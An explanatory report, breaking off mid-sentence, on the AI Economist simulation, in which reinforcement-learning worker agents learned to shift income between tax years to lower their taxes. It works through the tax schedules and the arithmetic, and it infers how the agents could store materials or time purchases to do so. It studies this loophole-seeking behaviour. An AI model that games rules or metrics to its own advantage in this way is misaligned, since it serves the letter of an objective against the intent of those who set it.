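# How simulated taxpayers trained by reinforcement learning time their income to pay less tax

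## Who were the simulated workers, and how were they taxed?

The AI Economist is a computer simulation of a small economy with an income tax. Its workers, trained by reinforcement learning, earned a lot in some tax years and little in others, so they owed less tax than if they had earned the same total evenly. They did this under tax schedules whose rates fall at some point as income rises, but not under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, whose rates only rise.

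A research team at the software company Salesforce built the simulation with David Parkes of Harvard University. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) presented a first version with four workers. A reworked version, also titled *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), appeared in the journal *Science Advances*, with economies of four and ten workers. The team wanted to know whether a learning program could design a better income tax than the formulas of economic theory, so they needed workers who would respond to each tax in their own interest. The workers' uneven earning was an unplanned result, which the team named *tax gaming*. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) later built on the idea, using language models for both the workers and the tax-setter.

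### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an *agent*, repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In the AI Economist, the policy is a neural network that gives every available action a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training runs the agent through the same kind of situation many times and adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

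The designers set the simulation's rules and the reward, but they don't write the strategies or instruct the workers to pay attention to the tax calendar. Training can find any strategy that earns reward under those rules. Each worker's reward comes from a score that rises with the money it holds and falls with the labour it has done.

### Wood, stone and houses

The workers live on a grid of square cells, 25 by 25 for four workers and 40 by 40 for ten. Zheng and colleagues call the game Gather-Trade-Build (Gather-and-Build in 2020). A worker can walk in four directions, and it picks up wood or stone by stepping onto a cell that holds some. It can offer to buy or sell a unit of either material for a whole number of coins from 0 to 10. If it has a unit of wood and a unit of stone, it can build a house on the cell where it stands, which uses up the materials and earns it coins. It can also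 do nothing. An episode, or one complete run of the simulation, lasts 1,000 time steps, and every worker acts at every step.

Materials are scarce. In *The AI Economist*, a preprint of the journal paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) gave each empty source cell a 1% chance of refilling at each step, so a harvested cell stays empty for about a hundred steps on average. Moving and gathering each take 0.21 units of labour, a trade takes 0.05, and building a house takes 2.1. These amounts are the same for all workers, who all start with no coins.

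The workers differ in *build-skill*, the number of coins a worker receives for a house. It can range from 10 to 30 and stays fixed for the whole episode. In the 2020 version, the four workers received 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. Zheng and colleagues think of this money as coming from a wider economy outside the grid, which values some workers' houses more than others'. Building houses is the only source of new coins, since trade only moves existing coins between workers.

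These differences produced a division of labour. A worker who gets 11.3 coins for a house uses up wood and stone that it might have sold for nearly as much, and spends 2.1 units of labour building, so it does better selling materials. In an untaxed episode described in the 2020 paper, the two least skilled workers only collected and sold materials, one wood and the other stone. The most skilled worker spent almost all its time buying materials and building, while the remaining one built a few houses early on and then switched to selling. Incomes ended up very unequal.

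Workers' access to wood and stone depends on the map. In Open-Quadrant, water divides the grid into four connected regions: one with wood, one with stone, one with both and one with neither. In Split-World, which has ten workers, impassable water cuts the grid in half, and only the upper half has wood. The detailed 2022 analysis of tax gaming used Open-Quadrant with four workers.

### The tax and the share-out

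An episode consists of ten *tax years* of 100 steps each. On the first step of each year, the planner sets and announces that year's tax rates. At the end of the year, the program calculates each worker's income and collects the tax. Income is the change in a worker's coins since the year began, so unsold wood and stone do not count, and money spent on materials lowers income in the year it is spent. Each year's tax depends only on that year's income. Workers cannot average their income over several years or carry a loss forward.

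The schedule works by brackets, as the US income tax does. Six cutoffs divide income into seven bands, and each band has its own *marginal rate*, the share of the next unit of income that goes in tax. If bracket *j* starts at *b*ⱼ, ends at *b*ⱼ₊₁ and has the rate *τ*ⱼ, the tax on an income *z* is

*T*(*z*) = Σⱼ *τ*ⱼ × max(0, min(*z*, *b*ⱼ₊₁) − *b*ⱼ).

The part after the multiplication sign is the amount of income in bracket *j*. It is zero if the worker's income doesn't reach the bracket, and the bracket's full width if the income exceeds its upper cutoff. The planner can change the rates but not the cutoffs. The table below gives the brackets, the rates of the US-style schedule, and the tax bill for a worker who earns 200 coins in a year.

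| Bracket (coins) | US Federal rate | Part of a 200-coin income in the bracket | Tax (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9.7 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.97 |
| 9.7 to 39.475 | 12% | 29.775 | 3.57 |
| 39.475 to 84.2 | 22% | 44.725 | 9.84 |
| 84.2 to 160.725 | 24% | 76.525 | 18.37 |
| 160.725 to 204.1 | 32% | 39.275 | 12.57 |
| 204.1 to 510.3 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| above 510.3 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 45.32 |

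The worker pays 45.32 coins, or 22.7% of its income, although its marginal rate is 32%.

The program then divides all of the year's tax revenue equally among the workers, regardless of how much each paid. Suppose the other three workers earned 100, 40 and 20 coins. They owe 18.17, 4.66 and 2.21, which brings total revenue to about 70.36, and each worker receives 17.59. The top earner, who earned 200 coins, finishes the year with about 172, and the lowest earner, who earned 20, finishes with about 35. Sharing the revenue also slightly reduces the gain from avoiding tax. In a four-worker economy, a worker gets back a quarter of every coin it pays, so it gains three-quarters of a coin by cutting its bill by one coin, compared with nine-tenths in a ten-worker economy.

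The cutoffs are the US tax thresholds for single filers in 2019, with one coin equal to $1,000. The IRS (2018), the US tax agency, announced these six thresholds, from $9,700 to $510,300, on 15 November 2018. Zheng and colleagues label them as the 2018 schedule, perhaps because of the announcement date. The error doesn't affect the simulation, but the cutoffs won't match the 2018 tax tables.

Income in this world comes in lumps. The most skilled worker in the 2020 version earns 22.2 coins per house, more than twice the width of the lowest bracket. If that worker collects its own materials and sells nothing, its eighth house of the year takes it past 160.725 coins, and it needs 23 houses to reach the top bracket. The researchers tuned skills and the labour each task required so that incomes were spread over the brackets roughly as they are in the United States. In the four-worker world of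 2022, the bracket from 204 to 510 coins directly affected only the most skilled worker.

### Four ways of setting the rates

Zheng and colleagues compared four planners, all bound to the same seven brackets and the same equal share-out.

Two of the planners never change their rates. The *free market* planner taxes nothing. The *US Federal* planner applies the rates in the table above, from 10% to 37%, in every year of every episode. Its schedule is *progressive*, meaning that marginal rates rise with income. The rate jumps up at every cutoff, and a cutoff like this is called an *upward kink*.

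The third planner uses a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001 for an economy in which each person makes a single decision, how much to work. For the marginal rate at income *z* it gives

*τ*(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*) × *e*(*z*)).

Here *G* is the average weight that the planner's objective gives to people who earn more than *z*. If that weight is small, the rate is high. The term *a* compares the income of people right at *z* with the number of people above. A higher rate at *z* discourages people there from earning more, but collects money from everybody above them, so the best rate is lower where many people earn about *z* and few earn more. The term *e* is the *elasticity of taxable income*, which is the percentage change in reported income when the share kept after tax rises by one percent. The best rate is lower when income responds more strongly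 to tax. With 1 − *G* at 0.5 and *a* at 1, an elasticity of 1 gives a rate of 33% and an elasticity of 3 gives 14%.

The Saez planner depends heavily on the elasticity it is given, and the two papers chose this value differently. In 2020 the researchers estimated it by regression from the 30,000 most recent incomes and tax rates. In 2022 a regression gave about 0.87 for the four-worker world, but they used about 3 because it produced the best social results among a wide range of values they tried. This makes the 2022 comparison fairer to the Saez formula.

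Applied to this economy, the formula gives a mostly regressive schedule, with marginal rates that fall as income rises. Saez's approach can also produce rising rates, but the shape of the simulated incomes makes them mostly fall here. The researchers capped build-skill, so the economy lacks the long tail of very high incomes found in real economies. A high marginal rate near the top would collect little because hardly anyone earns more than that.

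The fourth planner is a learning agent. Zheng and colleagues call it the AI Economist, which is also the name of their project, so this report calls it "the trained planner". At the start of each tax year, a neural network either picks a new rate for each bracket, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, or keeps the old one. That allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The network receives the workers' holdings, the state of the market and last year's incomes, but not the workers' skills, so it cannot tax ability directly. It must also apply the same schedule to everyone.

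The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which the researchers defined in two ways. The first definition multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total of the workers' coins, and equality is a number between 0 (one worker owns everything) and 1 (all own the same), derived from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. By this measure, an economy with 900 coins and an equality of 0.6 scores higher than one with 1,000 coins and an equality of 0.5. The second definition adds up the workers' utility scores, weighting each in inverse proportion to the worker's coins, so a worker with a fifth of another's coins counts five times as much. Neither definition penalises tax gaming itself, so a planner trained on them has a reason to discourage it only where it reduces equality or output.

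The tax schedules this training produced are unlike any in actual tax law. In the four-worker world of 2022, the trained planner on average set its highest marginal rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the bands to either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. A worker whose income rises through the year therefore faces high marginal rates in the middle band and a lower rate above 160.725 coins. A threshold where the marginal rate falls as income rises is called a *downward kink*, and the US Federal schedule has none.

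The two papers differ somewhat on the tax rate for the highest incomes. In the 2020 paper, the trained planner settled on a higher rate for income above 510 coins than either the US Federal or the Saez schedule. In the 2022 paper, it raised rates on the first, third and fourth brackets during training and kept them low elsewhere. Both papers report low rates between 160 and 510 coins, where the best-paid worker has the most room to earn.

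These shapes are averages, and the planner can announce new rates every year, so a worker in a particular episode can face a different schedule. The shapes also depend on the setting. In Split-World, with the equality-times-productivity objective, the planner taxed the 204 to 510 band less than incomes below 84 when the two most skilled workers lived in the half with wood, and more when they did not. Zheng and colleagues say they cannot offer an intuitive explanation for such patterns. When the researchers repeated training in the same setting from different random starting points, the schedules were similar, with a median distance of 0.15 on their measure, compared with 0.57 for schedules from different settings.

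### Gaming, evasion and working less

A taxpayer can end up with a smaller bill in several ways, and the simulation leaves only some of them open.

*Tax evasion* means illegally not reporting income. The simulated workers cannot do this because they file no return; the program measures the change in each worker's coins and taxes all of it. *Tax gaming* means earning different amounts in different tax years to owe less in total, with all income reported. Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction and note that earlier simulation and learning research on taxpayers had mostly looked at evasion. They sometimes also call the workers' behavior "tax avoidance", which is reasonable, since it breaks no rule of the simulation.

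Working less is harder to tell apart from gaming because it also lowers the tax bill, so a falling bill is not by itself evidence of gaming. If the tax takes a third of the payment for the next house, the house may no longer be worth the labour, and a worker who skips it earns less and owes less. Every planner that taxes workers causes some reduction in work. In the simulation, as in textbook economics, total output was highest in the free market and fell when taxes were introduced.

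To separate tax saved by timing income from tax saved by earning less, the researchers compared the tax each worker owed over an episode with what it would have owed if it had earned the same total in ten equal yearly amounts. This second figure is the *smoothed benchmark*, and the two can differ only if income varies between years. For example, a worker that earns 100 coins a year for ten years under the US Federal rates owes 18.17 coins a year, or about 182 in all. If it works less and earns 90 a year, its total tax drops to about 158, but the benchmark drops by the same amount, so the measured saving is zero.

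An uneven income can be taxed more or less than a steady one with the same total, depending on the schedule. In a plain-language account of the project, Salesforce AI Research attributes the gaming to regressive rates, which are lower in higher brackets. That description mostly fits the Saez schedule. The trained planner's rates rise, then fall, and in the 2020 version rise again, so whether an uneven income saves tax under them depends on which brackets the good and bad years are in.

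## When does uneven income lower a tax bill?

Uneven income lowers a tax bill when the extra income in good years is taxed at lower marginal rates than the income missing from bad years would have been. Suppose a worker earns one coin less this year and one coin more next year. Its total income stays the same, and its total tax changes by next year's marginal rate minus this year's. Moving a coin from a year with a marginal rate of 50% to a year with a marginal rate of 20% saves 0.3 coins.

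Timing matters only because each year's tax is calculated separately. Economists usually trace the problem to Vickrey (1939), as the Yale economist Aleh Tsyvinski does. Vickrey objected to taxing each period's income independently because fluctuating and steady incomes then bear unequal burdens. Someone with a fluctuating income pays more than someone who earns the same total steadily if the tax is progressive, but less if marginal rates fall as income rises.

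### Two years and 300 coins

A worker could earn 300 coins over two years either as 150 and 150 or as 50 and 250. The uneven pattern shifts 100 coins from one year to the other, where they are taxed at the rates for income between 150 and 250 coins instead of those for income between 50 and 150. The worker pays less tax overall if the rates on the higher range are lower.

Under the US Federal rates, uneven income raises the worker's total tax, because the worker saves 23.32 coins in the bad year but pays 32.52 more in the good one. Uneven income lowers the total under a toy schedule that charges 50% on the first 100 coins and 20% on everything above. The worker then saves 35 coins in the bad year and pays only 20 more in the good one.

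| Schedule | Tax on 150 and 150 | Tax on 50 and 250 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal | 60.35 | 69.55 | +9.20 |
| Flat 30% | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 50% up to 100 coins, 20% above | 120 | 105 | −15 |

Under the toy schedule, the worker could cut the bill further, to 90 coins, by earning all 300 coins in one year and none in the other.

Under a flat tax, the timing of income has no effect on the total tax bill only if no year ends in a loss. A worker that spends more on materials than it earns in a year has a negative income, on which it owes nothing and gets nothing back. If it loses 50 coins in one year and earns 150 in the next, a flat 30% tax takes 45 coins, although 30% of its total income is only 30.

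### Jensen's inequality

The pattern in the table is a case of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. A function is *convex* if its slope never decreases. The slope of the tax function *T* is the marginal rate, so *T* is convex when marginal rates never fall as income rises. For a convex *T* and yearly incomes *z*₁ to *z*ₙ with average *z̄*, the theorem gives

*T*(*z*₁) + … + *T*(*z*ₙ) ≥ *n* × *T*(*z̄*).

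The right-hand side is the smoothed benchmark. If marginal rates never rise with income, the inequality reverses, and uneven income is taxed the same as smoothed income or less. Under a flat rate, the two sides are equal.

The theorem applies regardless of why income is uneven. Under the US Federal rates, no worker can owe less than its smoothed benchmark, whatever it has learned. Zheng and colleagues saw no tax gaming under that schedule, but their measure could not have detected any. Under a schedule whose rates only fall as income rises, a worker whose income varies by accident will tend to owe less than the benchmark.

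With tax brackets it is also possible to say how much each cutoff contributes. The tax on an income equals the lowest bracket's rate times the whole income, plus a correction for every cutoff the income exceeds: the change in rate at that cutoff times the income above it. Suppose a worker earns *m* − *d* in one year and *m* + *d* in the other. Compared with earning *m* twice, a cutoff at *b* where the rate changes by Δ alters the two-year bill by

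Δ × (*d* − |*m* − *b*|)

if *b* lies between the two incomes, and by nothing otherwise.

For incomes of 50 and 250 under the US Federal rates, *m* is 150 and *d* is 100. The two-point rate increase at 84.2 coins adds 0.68 coins to the penalty, the eight-point increase at 160.725 adds 7.14, and the three-point increase at 204.1 adds 1.38, for the total of 9.20 in the table. Most of the penalty comes from the eight-point increase, which is large and close to the worker's average income. A worker that averages 120 coins and swings between 90 and 150 stays inside a single bracket and pays no penalty.

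For real taxpayers, too, the cost of uneven income depends on how marginal rates change as income rises and falls. The Tax Policy Center's *Taxes and Income Volatility* uses a model of the US tax to raise and lower taxable income by 25%. The average cost is about 0.4% of after-tax income. It is highest for incomes of $10,000 to $20,000 and of $75,000 to $100,000, where marginal rates can climb quickly. People with incomes of $1 million or more lose less, because a swing of that size rarely takes them into another bracket.

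The effects can be much larger once benefits are included, and they can go in either direction. *Variable Earnings and Nonlinear Taxation* (Moffitt and Rothschild, 1983) applies Jensen's inequality to the 1982 US tax and benefit system. It calculates the steady income that would leave a family with the same average after-tax income as its fluctuating earnings, then divides it by the family's expected earnings. The ratio is below one if the system penalises variation and above one if it rewards it. The estimates range from 0.78 to 1.38.

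The high figure came from Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash benefit for poor families. In most states a family lost 67 cents of benefit for each dollar it earned until the benefit ran out, and then faced only the much lower income tax rates, a downward kink. For a family that expected to earn $5,000, the most variable earnings the two economists considered were worth as much as a guaranteed $6,900. Social Security had the opposite effect. Pensioners lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar they earned above about $5,000, a sharp upward kink. For someone who expected to earn $7,500, highly variable earnings were worth almost $2,000 less than a guaranteed $7,500.

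Moffitt and Rothschild treated earnings as random, so the families in their study gained or lost from the kinks by chance, not by planning. Their results do show that a tax system with rising statutory rates can still contain large downward kinks. The simulation's US Federal planner has none because it copies only the income tax rates and distributes revenue equally, with no benefit that shrinks as a worker earns more.

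### Schedules that rise and then fall

Jensen's inequality is enough to determine whether uneven income lowers a tax bill when a schedule's rates only rise or only fall with income, but the rates in the trained planner's schedules do both. An invented schedule with a similar shape and easier numbers illustrates this case. It taxes income up to 40 coins at 20%, income from 40 to 160 at 50%, income from 160 to 510 at 20%, and income above 510 at 60%.

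This schedule can be read as a 20% tax with two surcharges. The first adds 30 percentage points to the tax on the 120 coins between 40 and 160, so a worker who earns 160 or more in a year pays an extra 36 coins. The worker then pays no further surcharge that year unless its income passes 510 coins. The second surcharge adds 40 points to the tax on each coin above 510.

Suppose a worker earns 1,810 coins over ten years. The 20% tax on that is 362 coins however the worker times its income. If it earns 181 coins every year, it pays the toll ten times, and its total bill is 722 coins. If it earns 510 in each of three years and 40 in each of the other seven, it pays the toll three times, and its bill is 470, which is 252 coins (about 35%) less.

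| How the worker earns 1,810 coins | Years with the toll | Coins taxed at 60% | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at 181 | 10 | 0 | 722 |
| Five years at 322, five at 40 | 5 | 0 | 542 |
| Three years at 510, seven at 40 | 3 | 0 | 470 |
| Two years at 745, eight at 40 | 2 | 470 | 622 |
| One year at 1,450, nine at 40 | 1 | 940 | 774 |

Making income more uneven does not always lower the tax bill. In the last row, the worker has moved so much income into one year that it owes more than it would have with a steady income. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues attributed tax gaming to lower top rates, but where the rate rises again at the very top, as it did under their trained planner, a worker saves the most by earning up to the top of the low-rate band in a good year. Earning more than that reduces the saving.

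Under the US Federal rates, the worker would owe about 494 coins with the three-and-seven pattern, compared with 392 for earning 181 coins a year for ten years.

### The lowest possible bill

A general way to check whether 470 is the best this worker can do is to use the *lower convex envelope* of *T*, which is the highest convex curve that never goes above *T*. On a graph of *T* with income across and tax upwards, the envelope is the shape of a string pulled taut along the underside. The string follows the graph where marginal rates keep rising. Below a downward kink, it leaves the graph and runs straight between the points of contact on either side.

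Each tax year is a point on the graph. Averaging a worker's points gives the worker's average income and average tax, and this average cannot lie below the string. It can lie on the string if the worker splits the years in the right proportion between two neighbouring points where the string touches the graph. So the lowest average tax for a given average income is the height of the string at that income.

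With the invented schedule, the string leaves the graph at an income of 40, where the tax is 8, and meets it again at 510, where the tax is 138. Its slope between those points is 130 ÷ 470, or about 27.7%. At an average income of 181, its height is 8 + 141 × 130 ÷ 470 = 47 coins a year, or 470 over ten years, so no other pattern with the same average income is taxed less. The share of good years that gives this lowest tax is (181 − 40) ÷ 470 = 0.3.

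A worker that can time its income freely effectively faces a different tax schedule from the one the planner announced. The planner's rates are 20%, 50%, 20% and 60%, but the worker faces 20% up to an average income of 40 coins, 27.7% from 40 to 510, and 60% above 510. The resulting schedule is always progressive because the envelope is always convex.

Workers who average less than 40 coins or more than 510 are already on the envelope, so they cannot save by earning unevenly and may well pay more. For example, someone who alternates between 0 and 80 coins owes 28 over two years, while someone who earns 40 in both owes 16. Uneven income can therefore raise a poor worker's tax bill under the same schedule that lowers a rich worker's.

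Even when a worker's average income is in the right range, uneven income lowers its tax only in some patterns. A worker that averages 100 coins a year saves nothing by alternating between high and low years. It owes 76 coins over two years whether it earns 100 and 100, 130 and 70, or 200 and 0. If it instead earns 220 coins in one year and 40 in each of the next two, it owes 96 coins over the three years, compared with 114 on a steady 100. Small departures from a steady 100 coins don't change its bill, and it saves only when one year's income goes well past the downward kink at 160.

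### Where incomes should gather

If workers time their income to save tax, the incomes they report should follow a recognisable pattern. Under the invented schedule, a worker with incomes between 40 and 510 coins in any two years can move income from the poorer year to the richer one without raising the total tax. The move lowers the tax whenever the poorer year is in the 50% band and the richer one is in the 20% band above it. The worker can continue until the poorer year's income falls to 40 or the richer year's reaches 510. After the worker has done this with every pair, at most one year's income is still between 40 and 510.

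So incomes should gather at the upward kinks at 40 and 510 and avoid the long stretch around the downward kink at 160. That stretch is much wider than the 50% band, since an income of 300 is also worth avoiding. A worker who earns 300 coins in each of two years pays the full extra tax from the 50% band twice. If the worker earned 510 in one year and 90 in the other, they would pay it only once, plus 15 coins for going 50 past the lower kink.

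Workers don't always save tax by moving income to an upward kink, a cutoff where the marginal rate rises. Under the US Federal rates, the envelope is the schedule itself, so a worker that averages 150 coins can't lower its tax by moving any year's income to a cutoff. It might still stop at a cutoff because it would earn less after tax from building the next house, but then it is choosing how much to work, not when to earn. Economists measure this kind of gathering at cutoffs with a formula based on the change in the marginal rate. Under a schedule whose rates only fall, as the Saez planner's mostly do, there are no upward kinks, and a worker pays the least tax by earning as much as it can in some years and little or nothing in the others.

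The trained planner of 2022 set its highest average rates between 39 and 160 coins. If the argument is right, few incomes under that planner should fall around 160.725 and many should fall near 39.475. Incomes should also cluster just below 510.3 in any episode where the planner taxes the top bracket more than the one beneath it. The published counts are partly consistent with this. Zheng and colleagues found at least 64% more incomes between 204 and 510 coins than under the other planners, and 92% fewer above 510. But counts for whole brackets cannot show whether incomes sit near the edge, and a low rate between 204 and 510 also gives a skilled worker a reason to earn more every year, without any timing.

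### What limits the saving

A worker can use the low-rate band only if it can earn enough in one year to reach it. If the worker with 1,810 coins could never earn more than 322 in a year, it would need five good years and would save 180 coins instead of 252. If it could never earn more than 160, it would save nothing, because up to that point the invented schedule's rates only rise.

The simulation's rules put a rough ceiling on yearly income. A worker that starts the 100-step tax year without materials needs at least four steps per house, one each to get wood, get stone, reach a free cell and build. It can therefore build at most 25 houses, ignoring the bonus units some workers collect when they gather. A worker that starts with a stock of materials can build faster and exceed this limit. With the 2020 skills, the best builder would earn 555 coins from 25 houses, the next best about 412,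 and the least skilled about 282. Workers also lose time walking between cells and waiting for materials to grow back. It makes sense, then, that Zheng and colleagues describe gaming as something high-income workers do.

The number of good years must also be a whole number. The three-and-seven pattern fits an average income of 181 coins exactly, but a worker that averages 200 would need 3.4 good years out of ten to lower its bill to the envelope's 523 coins. The best it can do is four years at 440 and six at 40, for a bill of 544, which is still far below the 760 it would owe on a steady income. House payments also limit how precisely a builder can set its income. A builder that gets 22.2 coins per house can end a year on 488.4 or 510.6 coins, but it cannot stop exactly at 510 unless it also trades.

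Changing rates are a more serious complication, because the Saez and trained planners can change them every year and workers observe the current year's rates but not the next year's. A worker that puts off income in the hope of a low rate may not get one. Since the bracket cutoffs stay fixed, a worker that can't predict next year's rates can plan with the average rate in each bracket. The envelope of that average schedule then shows the tax it can expect, provided its own income doesn't influence the planner.

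Uneven income can also lower a tax bill when rates change between years, even if neither year's schedule has kinks. If a flat tax is 20% this year and 40% next year, a worker that earns 150 coins in each year owes 90 in total. It owes 70 if it earns 250 this year and 50 next year, and 110 if it does the reverse. Jensen's inequality doesn't explain the difference because each year's tax is flat, and the worker gains only if it anticipates the change. A bill below the smoothed benchmark can therefore result from a change in rates between years as well as from the shape of a single year's schedule.

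Because tax revenue is shared equally, a worker in a four-worker economy gains only three-quarters of the tax it avoids. If only one worker times its income and saves 252 coins of tax, everyone's share falls by 63 coins over the ten years. That worker gains 189 coins overall, and the other three together lose the same amount. If all four had the same income and timed it identically, each would pay 252 coins less in tax and receive 252 less in shared revenue, so none would gain.

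## How can a learning agent move income from one year to another?

The workers' reward depends on the coins they hold and the labour they have done. Tax years affect the reward only because the program takes coins away at the end of each one. The reward gives workers no reason to prefer steady income or steady work. The rules also let them carry wood and stone into the next year without owing tax on them.

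### What the workers are rewarded for

Zheng and colleagues score each worker with a utility function. For a worker that holds *C* coins and has done *L* units of labour since the episode began, utility is

*u* = (*C*⁰·⁷⁷ − 1) / 0.77 − *L*.

The exponent is 0.77, which is one minus a parameter that the researchers set to 0.23. Because it is below one, each extra coin adds less utility than the one before. Another coin adds about 0.35 to the utility of a worker with 100 coins, and about 0.20 to that of a worker with 1,000. Each unit of labour always lowers utility by one point.

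The reward at each step is the change in utility since the previous step. Over the 1,000 steps of an episode the rewards add up to

(*u*₁ − *u*₀) + (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + (*u*₁₀₀₀ − *u*₉₉₉) = *u*₁₀₀₀ − *u*₀.

The values in between cancel, so if we ignore discounting for now, a worker's total reward depends only on the coins it has and the labour it has done by the end. Two workers that finish with 1,000 coins after 400 units of labour get the same total reward, even if one earned the same amount every year and the other earned nearly everything in three years.

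The simulated workers spend nothing on living, which is unusual for an economic model. People in such models often spend each year's income in that year and value an extra coin less in a rich year than in a poor one, so they prefer a steady income. The simulated workers also don't get tired, so the twentieth house of the year takes the same 2.1 units of labour as the first. Shifting income between years therefore has few drawbacks to offset the tax saving. The worker in the previous section gained 189 coins by timing its income. If it would otherwise have finished with 1,200 coins, that gain is worth about 36 points, enough to offset the labour of building 17 houses.

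Discounting complicates this a little. During training, a reward that arrives *k* steps after a choice counts for 0.998ᵏ of its value, or 82% after one tax year and 37% after five. Zheng and colleagues chose the figure for practical reasons and did not tune it. It makes the workers somewhat impatient, so a tax saving has to be large enough to justify a long wait. Take a worker in the four-worker economy that could earn a coin at the end of this year, at a marginal rate of 50%, or at the end of next year, at 20%. Counting the quarter of its own tax that it gets back, it keeps 0.625 coins if it earns now and 0.85 if it waits. The 0.85 counts as 0.70 after a year's discounting, so waiting is still better. It would stop being better if next year's rate were above about 32%. (This leaves out labour, which the worker may also be able to put off.)

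Discounting also makes a tax bill count for less the later it is paid. A worker that builds a house on the first step of a new year, instead of the last step of the old one, gets its coins one step later but pays the tax 100 steps later. It therefore has a small reason to delay building a house at the end of the year, even under a flat tax. But a worker that did this every year would still have roughly equal yearly incomes, so this incentive cannot explain large swings in income.

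### Storing income as wood and stone

A worker receives the coins for a house on the step when it builds the house, so it can move that income to a later year only by keeping the materials and building later. Because the tax counts only coins, the worker owes nothing on the materials until it sells them or builds with them. The published rules include no storage limit or storage fee.

In this example, a builder receives 22.2 coins per house and gathers its own materials. Over two years it can collect enough materials for 24 houses. The table compares a steady plan with an uneven one under the invented tax schedule from the previous section (20% up to 40 coins, 50% from 40 to 160, 20% from 160 to 510 and 60% above).

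| | Steady plan, each year | Uneven plan, first year | Uneven plan, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of wood and stone gathered | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| Houses built | 12 | 1 | 23 |
| Income (coins) | 266.4 | 22.2 | 510.6 |
| Tax (coins) | 89.28 | 4.44 | 138.36 |

Both plans involve 48 units of material, 24 houses and 532.8 coins of income, and about the same labour apart from some walking. By changing only the order of its work, the builder reduces its tax from 178.56 coins under the steady plan to 142.80 under the uneven one.

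A worker with time to spare could get the same result by doing nothing in the first year and working hard in the second. During the idle year, about 63% of the cells that started empty will refill if nobody harvests them. But each cell holds only one unit, and other workers can take it. A builder that is already busy for all 100 steps of a year can't make up for an idle year. Storing materials suits such a builder better because it uses the low year's steps, and each house in the high year then takes only two steps, one to move to a free cell and one to build.

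Buying materials ahead works less well, because the cost is deducted from an income that is already low. Suppose the same builder buys all 48 units in the first year, at 4 coins each, and builds one house. Its income that year is −169.8 coins. The builder gets no refund for the loss and can't carry it forward, so in the second year it owes tax on the full 510.6 coins.

| Plan for a builder that buys its materials | First-year income | Second-year income | Total tax |
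|---|---|---|---|
| 12 houses a year, buying as needed | 170.4 | 170.4 | 140.16 |
| 1 house then 23, buying everything in the first year | −169.8 | 510.6 | 138.36 |
| 1 house then 23, buying as needed | 14.2 | 326.6 | 104.16 |

The builder loses nearly all of the saving if it buys everything early. It does much better if the sellers hold the stock and it buys in the year when it builds. Buying early helps only when the builder's income is already in the 50% band. If it has made 150 coins this year and spends 100 on next year's materials, it cuts this year's tax by 50 coins. Its income next year will be 100 coins higher as a result, but if those coins fall in the band from 160 to 510, the extra tax is only 20 coins.

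Trade also links the workers' timing, since every coin the builder spends is income for a seller. If a builder buys 46 units at 4 coins each in one year, the gatherers receive 184 coins that year, which makes their incomes uneven from year to year whether or not that benefits them. The market also limits how quickly workers can trade, because each worker can have only five open orders for each material and an order expires after 50 steps. In the last year of an episode, workers gain nothing by storing wood and stone, because leftover materials add nothing to utility.

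All of this is an inference from the rules. Zheng and colleagues write that high-income workers moved labour, and therefore income, between tax years. They don't report whether those workers built up stocks, timed their purchases or simply worked less in some years. Rerunning the simulation and recording each worker's wood and stone at the end of every year could show which they did. The code is public in Salesforce's *Foundation + AI Economist* repository, which the company made read-only in November 2023.

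### What a worker can observe

To time its income, a worker needs information about the tax calendar. At every step, its network receives the current rate for each bracket, an indicator of how much of the tax year has passed, and the marginal rate at the worker's income so far this year. It also receives all workers' incomes from last year, sorted by size and without names. The rest of the input covers the worker's coins, wood, stone and skill, the state of the market, and a window of 11 by 11 cells around the worker.

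The agent doesn't receive next year's tax rates, and the papers don't list its exact income for the year so far among its inputs. Its current marginal rate shows roughly which bracket it is in, but not how close it is to the next cutoff. To work that out, it would have to remember how many coins it had when the year began. Its network has a recurrent layer, whose state carries over from one step to the next and can retain some information about earlier observations.

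A worker may not need much memory, though. Suppose training makes it more likely to build when its current marginal rate is low, and more likely to gather when the rate is high. Under the invented schedule, a builder that gets 22.2 coins per house would build two houses, reach 44.4 coins, and spend the rest of the year gathering. To profit from the low rate above 160 coins, it would also have to keep building through the 50% band in some years, which takes six more houses. That makes sense only if it has enough materials and time left. But the worker can see its stock, its marginal rate and the point in the year at every step, so it could alternate between low and high years by reacting to these three inputs, without planning ahead.

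### Learning from a bill that comes later

The harder problem is how training connects a choice to its tax, which arrives on the last step of the year. Suppose a worker with 1,000 coins earns 22.2 more by building a house. Its utility rises at once by about 4.5 points for the coins and falls by 2.1 for the labour, a reward of 2.4. If the income falls in the 50% band, the tax later lowers utility by about 1.7 points, after the worker gets back its share of the revenue. In a 20% band, the loss is about 0.7. The house is therefore worth about 0.7 points after tax in the 50% band and 1.7 in the 20% band, before subtracting the labour of getting the materials. In either band, the reward on the step when the worker builds the house is 2.4.

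The bill is also a single sum for the whole year, and it depends on up to 100 choices by the worker. The worker receives a share of everyone's tax on the same step, so the reward on that step also rises and falls with what the other workers earned. In *Add UBI Component*, a proposed extension, sarahlc888 pointed out that one method in the code handles both the tax and its redistribution.

Zheng and colleagues trained the workers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017. In each round, 30 copies of the simulation, each with four workers, run under the current policy for 200 steps, or two tax years. This produces 24,000 recorded choices. The program also trains a *value function*, a network that estimates how much discounted reward a worker can expect from its current situation onward. The *advantage* of an action, written *A*,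 is how much better the outcome was than the value function predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

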